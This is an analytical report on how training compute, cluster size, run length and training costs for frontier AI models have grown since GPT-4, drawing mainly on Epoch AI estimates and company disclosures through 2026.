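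Revising the compute estimate for one model affects a regression less than a comparison of two record-setting models. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1e26 FLOP, between the earlier estimate of 6.4e25 and the 3.8e26 in its other table. In a sample of a few dozen models, changing one estimate by a factor of two or three moves the slope only slightly. For comparison, an Epoch AI study of how long training runs take included 38 top-5 language models released after 2020 that had training time estimates.

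### How slowly the fit responds to change

A line fitted to all the data since 2020 gives the average growth rate for the whole period, so a recent change has little effect on it. The table shows the rate a seven-year fit would give if growth had been exactly 5x a year and then changed for the last year or two. The figures are calculated assuming that the models are evenly spread over time and that all the compute estimates are accurate.

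| Growth after the change | Fitted rate if the change lasted one year | Fitted rate if it lasted two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6x | 3.6x |
| 2x a year | 4.8x | 4.2x |
| 10x a year | 5.2x | 5.7x |

The fitted rate would still round to 5x after a year without growth, and even two years of growth at 2x a year would leave it inside the published interval of 4x to 6x. A fit to the real sample would reflect a slowdown even more slowly, because many of the smaller new runs would never enter the top 5.

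## The largest known runs since GPT-4

A trend fitted over several years hardly responds to a recent change, so a slowdown since 2025 should show up first in individual training runs. The table lists the largest runs since GPT-4 with usable evidence, along with GPT-5, which was much smaller than the other runs from 2025 onwards. The single figures are Epoch AI's. The range for GPT-4.5 comes from the hardware evidence, and the range for GPT-6 Astra is calculated from the number of chips OpenAI announced.

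| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Likely | Chips and running time, from secondhand reports |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Low-precision | Hardware details combined with test scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | High-precision | Parameters and tokens |
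| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5e26 or 4.6e26 | Likely or High-precision | Cluster, running time and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8e26 (9.2e25 to 7.0e26) | Likely | Probably chips and running time |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | Speculative | Scaled up from Grok 3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | Speculative | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 4e26 to 3e27 | Bounds only | Announced chips, with assumed running time, utilization and number format |

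The grades "Likely" and "Speculative" come from the model table that Epoch AI extended to June 2026. The precision labels come from Epoch AI's June 2025 list of large models. The two sources give different figures for Grok 3, so both appear here.

The record for training compute has risen in jumps. On these figures, Gemini 1.0 Ultra held it for 14 months, until Grok 3 used seven to nine times as much compute. Llama 3.1 405B, the best-documented model in the table, never held the record.

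### Growth rates between end points

The growth rate between two models is the ratio of their compute, spread over the years between their releases. For GPT-4 and Grok 4:

(5.0e26 ÷ 2.1e25)^(1 ÷ 2.32 years) = 3.9x a year

The table repeats this calculation for other later models, always starting from GPT-4. The last two columns show the rate if the estimate for the later model is wrong by a factor of three. All the rates are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.

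| End point | Years after GPT-4 | Growth per year | If the later model used a third as much | If it used three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, at 4.6e26 | 1.93 | 4.9x | 2.8x | 8.7x |
| Grok 3, at 3.5e26 | 1.93 | 4.3x | 2.4x | 7.6x |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.96 | 4.4x | 2.5x | 7.7x |
| Grok 4 | 2.32 | 3.9x | 2.4x | 6.3x |
| GPT-5 | 2.40 | 1.6x | 1.0x | 2.5x |
| Grok 4, if nothing larger existed by the end of September 2026 | 3.55 | 2.4x | 1.8x | 3.3x |

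A threefold error in a later model's compute estimate can turn growth of 3.9x a year into either a marked slowdown or the fastest growth since the 2010s. An equal error in the GPT-4 estimate would change the rate by the same factor in the opposite direction, and it would affect every row of the table. If GPT-4 used 6.3e25 FLOP, the growth rate to Grok 4 would be 2.4x a year.

Grok 4's training compute is less likely to be far above the estimate than the table suggests, because xAI's cluster could have supplied at most about 1.4e27 FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article in Transformer, reports that some people think xAI reached 1e27 FLOP, but treats the claim as dubious. That figure would imply growth of 5.3x a year from GPT-4, compared with 3.6x for the 4e26 FLOP that some independent analysts prefer.

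The growth rate also depends on which dates are used. GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, as Greg Brockman told Stratechery, but OpenAI released it seven months later. Counting from August 2022 to Grok 4's release lowers the rate from 3.9x to about 3.0x a year. This is somewhat too low, because Grok 4 must also have finished training before its release, but the rate would return to 3.9x only if xAI's delay was about as long as OpenAI's.

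The rates also depend on the date of the calculation. The day before Grok 3 came out, the largest known run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and growth since GPT-4 was 1.6x a year. The next day, it was 4.3x or 4.9x a year, depending on the estimate of Grok 3's training compute.

### The largest models and the best ones

GPT-5's row has such a low rate because the model was one of the best of its time but not one of the largest. It scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in Epoch AI's table, against 147 for Grok 4, and used about an eighth as much compute by estimate. The intervals around the two scores overlap, so GPT-5 may only have matched Grok 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, released three days apart in February 2025, show a sharper contrast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142 and GPT-4.5 scores 138, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than a tenth as much compute by Epoch AI's figures.

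Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, while training compute for the largest models had kept growing about 5x a year. It listed OpenAI's o3 as below that threshold but has never published an estimate for o3. It listed Llama 4 Behemoth as above the threshold, although its own estimate of 5.2e25 FLOP is only 2.5 times its estimate for GPT-4. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are better examples of larger models, since both used at least 16 times as much compute as GPT-4 and smaller reasoning models soon overtook them.

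Training compute therefore appears to have grown slowly after GPT-4 if we track the best models, but at close to the long-run rate if we track the largest. The claim that compute grows four- to fivefold a year is about the largest models.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had previously increased training compute roughly 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4 and probably less than a fifth as much as GPT-4.5. Timing explains part of the shortfall, because growth of 4x to 5x a year would have multiplied compute by only 28 to 48 over the 2.4 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But GPT-5 still used only about a tenth, or less, of the compute implied by that growth rate.

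Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning methods made post-training a much cheaper way to improve a model than pre-training. To illustrate, it assumes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training would then cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI believes that once the new methods arrived, around September 2024, tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training. If so, OpenAI could get the same improvement for a hundredth of the extra cost.

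The same methods let a developer cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep the $2 million of post-training, and still match the original model. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. These are Epoch AI's illustrative round numbers, but the argument holds as long as the saving is large.

This shows that OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself to get an even better model. Epoch AI attributes that choice mostly to time pressure. Reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments to find settings that worked at that scale, as well as more training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and some observers had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

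A shortage of chips may have contributed. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI would probably have had to commit about half its chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" because it also needed them for experiments and serving customers. Three months is, if anything, optimistic, since 250,000 H100s at 40% utilization in 16-bit would take nearly four months to perform 1e27 FLOP (calculated here).

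If training compute had grown 5x a year from GPT-4, GPT-5 would have been a 1e27 FLOP run. The chip shortage can explain why it wasn't, but not why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already found enough chips for a run the size of GPT-4.5's. Explaining that requires the argument about post-training or some other reason to prefer a small model, such as that smaller models are cheaper to serve. Epoch AI doubts that serving costs mattered much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it.

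GPT-4.5's weak results probably made the decision easier. You believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, an informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Outsiders inferred all of this, and You's account isn't independent support for Epoch AI's article because he commented on a draft of it. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, did describe the situation similarly, writing that pre-training was on hold until reasoning reached the point where each further gain requires multiplying compute, as it already does in pre-training.

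### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI's explanation for why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 implied that the drop would be temporary. Scaling up post-training takes relatively little compute only while it is a small part of the total. Once a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, tripling either one takes the same amount. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought post-training was growing too fast to continue at that rate for much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, but acknowledged that shortages of good pre-training data or reinforcement learning tasks could prove it wrong. Josh You separately expected no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

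GPT-6 Astra came out a little less than a year after the forecast, and OpenAI described it as the company's largest training run. If OpenAI meant the largest by number of operations, the forecast's main prediction was right. It may have meant the number of chips, but the hardware also suggests that the prediction was right. At 35% utilization in 16-bit precision, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would exceed the compute estimate for GPT-5 in nine days, the estimate for GPT-4.5 in 50 days, and the high end of the GPT-4.5 range, 7.0e26 FLOP, in 93 days (all calculated here).

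OpenAI seems to have returned to large-scale pre-training. Its research vice-president, Aidan Clark, said the company used the 100,000 GPUs for pre-training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Reinforcement learning would then have added to the total training compute, and OpenAI mentions large investments in both phases on its launch page.

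Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) is the only published account that gives a running time for Astra. It reports 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, without naming a source. The article calculates the cost by multiplying the GPU-hours by an assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so the cost can't be used to check the running time. If the running time is right, Astra used between 5.8e26 and 1.0e27 FLOP in 16-bit, or between 1.2e27 and 2.1e27 in 8-bit, at 30–40% utilization (calculated here). The top of the 8-bit range would be 100 times GPT-4's compute, an increase that OpenAI used to make in a single generation.

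You's forecast may therefore already have failed. At 40% utilization, the cluster would reach 1e27 FLOP in 116 days of 16-bit training or 58 days of 8-bit training. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the forecast failed without knowing how long the training ran and which number format it used.

The forecast about GPT-6 is also weak evidence on whether compute is back on its old trend. Growth from GPT-5 to Astra was at least 5x a year, even at the bottom of Astra's range, but mostly because GPT-5's training run was so small. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, growth was between 1.0x and 3.9x a year, assuming GPT-4.5 used 3.8e26 FLOP.

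### The missing estimates after mid-2025

In a September 2026 overview, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP ends before Grok 4, and its longer model table, which runs to June 2026, shows no larger run since. That table covers dozens of later models but has no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.3 Beta, Meta's Muse Spark, Claude Opus 4.5 or any of its successors, or any OpenAI flagship from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. It does have figures for GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, rare exceptions among the closed models released after Grok 4, but Epoch AI grades both Speculative.

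In the table, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is graded Confident and GPT-5.5 is graded Likely, but neither has a training compute figure. The grades presumably refer to other details of those entries.

If training compute had kept growing at 4x to 5x a year after GPT-4, the largest run at the end of September 2026 would have used between 2.9e27 and 6.3e27 FLOP (calculated here), which is 6 to 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. This gap opened after July 2025, when growth of 4x a year would have put the largest run at 5.2e26 FLOP, almost exactly the Grok 4 estimate.

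### Slower growth or missing disclosure

The lack of a new record is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Astra probably used more compute than Grok 4 but has no published estimate. The gap isn't unusually long either, since Grok 4 had held the record for 14 months when Astra came out, about as long as Gemini 1.0 Ultra held it before Grok 3.

Grok 3 brought the record back to the trend, but Astra probably didn't. If training compute had grown 4x a year from GPT-4, the largest run would have reached 2.6e27 FLOP by Astra's release date. At 40% utilization, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would need 300 days for that in 16-bit, or 150 days in 8-bit. At 5x a year, the largest run would have reached 5.6e27 FLOP, which would take about 180,000 GPUs running in 8-bit for six months. The full range for Astra's compute, 4e26 to 3e27 FLOP, implies growth of 2.3x to 4.2x a year since GPT-4. Only the top of that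 range matches the lower edge of the trend, and it requires both a long run and efficient 8-bit training.

Growth in the world's chip supply also makes a somewhat slower rate plausible. The combined peak 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The 4.6x in the article's title measures how many requests the chips could serve, which depends heavily on memory and is less relevant to training. If the largest run had grown only as fast as the chip stock since Grok 4, it would have reached about 1.5e27 FLOP by September 2026 (calculated here), near the middle of Astra's range. To grow 4x or 5x a year, the largest run would have had to take a bigger share of the world's chips, run for longer or use the chips more efficiently.

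A larger run at another company could still overturn this conclusion. OpenAI compared Astra only with its own earlier models, and other developers had enough hardware to follow the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, it could perform 2.9e27 FLOP in about four months. No developer has claimed a run of that size, but few now publish enough information to reveal one.

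The public record therefore stops at Grok 4 because developers haven't disclosed the compute of later models, but growth since then has probably been slower than the earlier 4x to 5x a year. That conclusion depends heavily on one model, Astra, whose compute is uncertain by a factor of about eight, and it could soon be out of date. OpenAI's next cluster will have 400,000 GPUs, according to Jensen Huang's remarks in PC Gamer. At 40% utilization in 16-bit, a cluster that size could perform 2.9e27 FLOP in 12 weeks.

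## What drove the growth: chips, running time and budgets

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster ones, running them for longer or keeping them busier. Training compute is the product of these four factors, so doubling the number of chips and running them 1.5 times as long triples it.

### How much each factor contributed

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the first three factors, using models released from 2018 onward that were in the top 10 by training compute at the time. The shares for running time and chip speed, and all figures in the last column, are this report's own calculations.

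| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% | 23x |
| Running time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% | 13x |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% | 8x |

Because the factors multiply, each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The number of chips, with a factor of 1.69, accounts for about 40%.

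Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.17x that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The product is lower because of gaps in the data. Epoch AI may know how many chips a developer used but not for how long, so it estimated each trend from a different set of models. When it used only models with data on all three factors and multiplied the factors for each model, the product grew 4.27x a year, which differs from 4.17x by well within the statistical error.

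Epoch AI left out utilization because it had estimates for only 22 models and the trend among them was slight, at 1.1x a year (90% interval 1.0x to 1.2x). If included, utilization would have accounted for about 7% of the growth. It can't contribute much for long, because it can't exceed 100%.

The result doesn't depend much on which models count as the frontier. Defining it as the top 5 models raises the share of growth due to more chips from 40% to 48%, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6x a year and changes little else.

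Individual jumps in compute can differ greatly from the average. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. The running time rose from two weeks to about 95 days, or 6.8x. If GPT-3 ran on V100s, the dominant chip at the time, the move to A100s added another 2.5x. The number of chips and utilization together would then account for the remaining 3.9x, making longer running time the largest contributor (all ratios calculated here).

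From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cluster grew from a reported 25,000 chips to 200,000, and each chip's peak speed rose 3.2x. Those two changes would account for all of the 24-fold increase in compute. The comparison is rough because xAI may not have used the full cluster throughout training.

### Faster supercomputers

A cluster's speed depends on how many chips it has and how fast they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 clusters and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. The speed of these leading clusters at 16-bit precision grew 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6x a year.

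Power use grew more slowly, at 2.0x a year, because computation per watt rose 1.34x a year. Almost all of that improvement came from newer chips, since cooling and power conversion already wasted little. Hardware costs grew 1.9x a year. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s that needed 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, an estimated 300 megawatts and an estimated $7 billion of hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could repeat GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours.

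Training compute could grow faster than cluster speed mainly because developers ran their clusters for longer. The table shows growth in three measures of cluster speed, each multiplied by growth in running time of 1.4x a year.

| Clusters included | Growth in speed | Growth with longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| All owners, 16-bit | 2.5x | 3.5x |
| Companies only, 16-bit | 2.7x | 3.8x |
| Companies only, fastest available format | 3.0x | 4.2x |

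The second row is more relevant than the first because companies train nearly all the largest models, and government and university clusters grew only 1.9x a year. The third row also includes the extra speed that newer chips offer in shorter number formats. Its growth rate matches that of training compute since 2018, but it applies only if developers used those formats. A company that kept training in 16-bit would have gained less.

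Pilz and colleagues also estimated how fast a cluster each large model's training run needed, by dividing its training compute by its running time and assuming 40% utilization. The required speed grew 3.4x a year, against 3.0x for company clusters, a difference that could easily be chance. If the difference was real, developers could have covered it by devoting a bigger share of a cluster to one run, because the largest company clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. Six years of growth at these rates would only double that share (calculated here).

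The researchers used an estimated trend wherever a model's running time was unknown, which makes the match less impressive. Their data also cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

### Longer training runs

Epoch AI estimates that running time for frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 1.3x to 1.5x, based on 38 models that were in the top 5 at release. This is a little below the 1.53x a year for the top 10 since 2018. Over five years, runs would become 5.4 times as long at the lower rate and 8.4 times as long at the higher one.

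There is an economic reason to expect this growth to end. Suppose a developer has a fixed sum of money and wants a finished model by a certain date. An early start leaves more time for training, but it means buying older chips and committing to older training methods. A later start allows better chips and methods but less time to use them. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated the best compromise. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years that ends on the deadline achieves a result proportional to

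L × e^(−gL)

A longer run raises the first term but lowers the second, because the developer had to start with worse technology. Their product is largest when L = 1 ÷ g.

Epoch AI now estimates that each year chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. That makes g equal to ln 1.35 + ln 3, or 1.40, and the best run length 0.72 years, or 8.6 months, which is the source of the nine-month limit. The interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and the main uncertainty is the speed of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved by only 2x a year, the best length would be 12 months, while at 6x it would be under six (calculated here).

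The limit also depends on what else improves while the developer waits. The table's first column of results comes from Sevilla and colleagues, who assumed slower algorithmic progress. The second uses the updated rates, with budgets growing 2.4x a year. All the figures in that column except the 8.6 months are this report's own calculations.

| What improves during the wait | Best length, original rates | Best length, updated rates |
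|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months | 10.2 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months | 5.3 months |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 6.9 months |

Epoch AI leaves rising budgets out of its main estimate because a developer can add newly bought chips partway through a run. Budgets still matter in that case, as the last row shows, because a developer who waits can spend more of the money on a run that uses better algorithms. The essay did not include this case until an update in May 2026.

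A developer would lose little by running a few months past the nine-month limit. At the updated rates, a run of six months or a year would achieve 94% of the best possible result, and an 18-month run 70% (calculated here).

The assumption of a fixed deadline is questionable because companies can and do postpone releases. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start runs at different times, so the largest new model in any given quarter tends to come from a developer whose run was close to the best length. Their argument applies less well to rented chips, because a developer who rents a small part of a large cloud can wait until near the deadline and then use many more chips for a short time. Hardware failures and uncertainty about future progress also favour shorter runs.

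On the trend since 2020, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI's interval spans August 2025 to September 2029. Reaching it in May 2027 would imply runs of about seven months by September 2026 (calculated here). If the unsourced report of 90 to 120 days for GPT-6 Astra is right and other recent runs are similar, growth in running time may have slowed well before the limit. Developers would then have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

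### How to price a training run

More chips and longer runs both cost money, but the cost of a run is much less than the price of the cluster, because the owner can use the chips again. Cottier and colleagues charge each run only for the value the hardware loses during training, plus electricity. They assume that the value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, in line with the improvement in newer chips, so hardware is worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. Their approximation for the hardware cost is

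hardware cost ≈ value at the start of training × years of training × 0.32

where 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss, 0.14 × ln 10. The value includes servers and networking as well as chips. For electricity, they multiply the chip-hours by each chip's average power draw, the overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity in the year of training.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy but that the training run cost only $40 million. If the chips were two years old when training began, they were worth about $420 million, and a 95-day run would have used up $35 million of that value (calculated here). Electricity would account for most of the remaining $5 million of the run's cost.

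Another way to estimate training cost is to multiply chip-hours by the rental price. The resulting estimates grow at similar rates but are about twice as high on average, partly because cloud companies charge more than developers pay to own chips or rent them under private agreements. Estimates for individual models are imprecise with either method. In the first version of their paper, Cottier and colleagues put the error at a factor of three to four for models trained on GPUs and a factor of five for those trained on Google's own chips, whose prices aren't public.

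### Grok 4's cost and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It calculated this in two ways, both using its estimate of 246 million H100-hours. Renting the chips at about $2 an hour would cost $490 million, and owning them would cost the same in depreciation and electricity. Because both calculations use the same number of hours, their agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of hours.

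The electricity estimate comes from the same chip-hours. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 2.03 for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. Average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak:

246 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 315 gigawatt-hours

Epoch AI rounds this to 310 gigawatt-hours, about what 31 average wind turbines produce in a year. At its assumed prices of $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $25 million to $62 million, so even much higher power prices would raise the total cost only modestly.

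The number of hours affects the cost and energy estimates much more. At 40% utilization in 16-bit precision, the run would have taken 350 million H100-hours, cost about $700 million and used about 440 gigawatt-hours at the same rates (calculated here).

### How fast costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to the end of 2023. The first version of their paper gave a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x, based on 45 models, and the current version gives a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x, based on 41. Epoch AI now lists cost growth of 3.5x a year on its dashboard, without explaining how it got that figure, but still lists 2.4x in its table of costs by model.

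Much of the difference probably comes from which models each figure covers. The 2.4x covers models of every kind, including Google models trained on cheap in-house chips. Without those Google models, the rate rises to 3.0x. The dashboard's compute trend covers only language models since 2020, and its cost figure may too. The choice of models mattered as much in earlier work. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found growth of 3.1x a year across all systems from 2009 to 2022, but only 1.6x for large systems since September 2015.

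The 3.5x growth in costs is at least consistent with the dashboard's other numbers. If compute grows 5x a year and costs grow 3.5x, each dollar buys 1.43x as much computation every year. That is close to the improvement in chips, which Epoch AI puts at 1.35x a year in its study of running times and 1.49x a year since 2023 on the dashboard.

Costs for individual models suggest a rate in between. The costs below, in 2023 dollars, come from Epoch AI's table, and the last column is calculated.

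| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | $2 million | 1.6e17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | $40 million | 5.3e17 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | $30 million | 1.7e18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | $50 million | 7.6e17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | $500 million | 1.0e18 |

Gemini Ultra looks cheap to train because Google doesn't pay a chip maker's markup, and because its chips had lost more than half their value by the time training began.

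From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost grew 2.9x a year. Cluster hardware costs rose 1.9x a year and runs lengthened 1.4x a year, which together imply a similar rate of 2.7x (both calculated here). A rate of 2.5x to 3x therefore has more support than 3.5x, though the estimates are too rough to rule out 3.5x. Company-wide spending on compute has grown 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, but it covers much more than final training runs.

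Training Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3. It cost 250 times as much, and each dollar bought 6.4 times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, and cheaper compute for the rest.

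## What the final training run leaves out

A figure such as Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP covers only the run that produced the released model. Before that run, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. This work takes most of their research compute, judging by the few companies whose accounts have become public.

### Research spending in company accounts

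Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. It based the estimate on documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September, which relied partly on projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It combined training and research into one figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

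Final runs of released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion in R&D compute, or about $480 million. Most of that went to GPT-4.5, whose final run would have cost about $390 million at the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for number of chips, running time and hourly price (calculated here). If all three were at the high end, final runs would still account for about a quarter of the total. Spreading the research cost over four years instead of two would raise R&D compute to $7 billion and lower the final runs' share to about 7%.

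OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew to about $9 billion in 2025, according to projections that Epoch AI cites. OpenAI therefore probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, GPT-5's final run would have cost about $93 million, or 1% of that year's spending on R&D compute. At the 12.5% utilization more typical of reinforcement learning, it would have been about 3% (both estimates calculated here).

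Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. The researchers compared this with the cost of the companies' final runs in four steps:

1. Take each company's R&D compute spending for the latest 12 months available.
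2. List the models it released in a 12-month window starting one quarter later, since developers pay for a model's compute before they release it.
3. Convert each model's training compute into chip-hours and then into dollars, at $1.50 to $3 an hour.
4. Repeat the calculation 50,000 times with different values for price, utilization and any uncertain FLOP figures.

The table shows the results. The cost of final runs is calculated from the other two figures.

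| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes MiniMax's research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is more likely to be too high, since its disclosed spending covers computing services it bought but not servers it owned. Denain and Wu give two ranges for the utilization of reinforcement learning, 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in the appendix. With the lower range, the same operations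 would cost more and the shares would rise.

Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that idea, unlike Z.ai's 12.3%, but the two companies' figures are almost the same without Hailuo. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

All these shares are of spending. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs, so the final run's share of FLOP is higher. If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% of spending would be about 18% of FLOP (calculated here).

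Anthropic's accounts are more recent but less detailed. Epoch AI puts the company's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving users. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and the filing gives more recent figures. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at least $5.9 billion of this went to training, research and internal use (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the $5.9 billion between training and research. A training run as expensive as Grok 4's would have used about 8% of that amount.

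### Run size and fleet size

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years while power capacity grew less than tenfold, because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

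The conversion assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay for installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The spending method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, about 30% more than the power-based figure, and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, close to the power-based figure. Capacity therefore grew 4.5x in 2025 by the power-based method and 3.2x by the spending method (calculated here).

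The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how long each fleet would take to perform 5e26 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Days to perform 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 8 |
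| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 15 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 24 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI labs, advertising systems and cloud customers. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a capacity figure of 1.4 gigawatts from an OpenAI memo. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

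No developer could devote all its chips to one run. They are spread over many sites, and serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. But even a single site can supply far more compute than past runs used. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. At that rate, it would complete about 70 in the time OpenAI took to train GPT-4.

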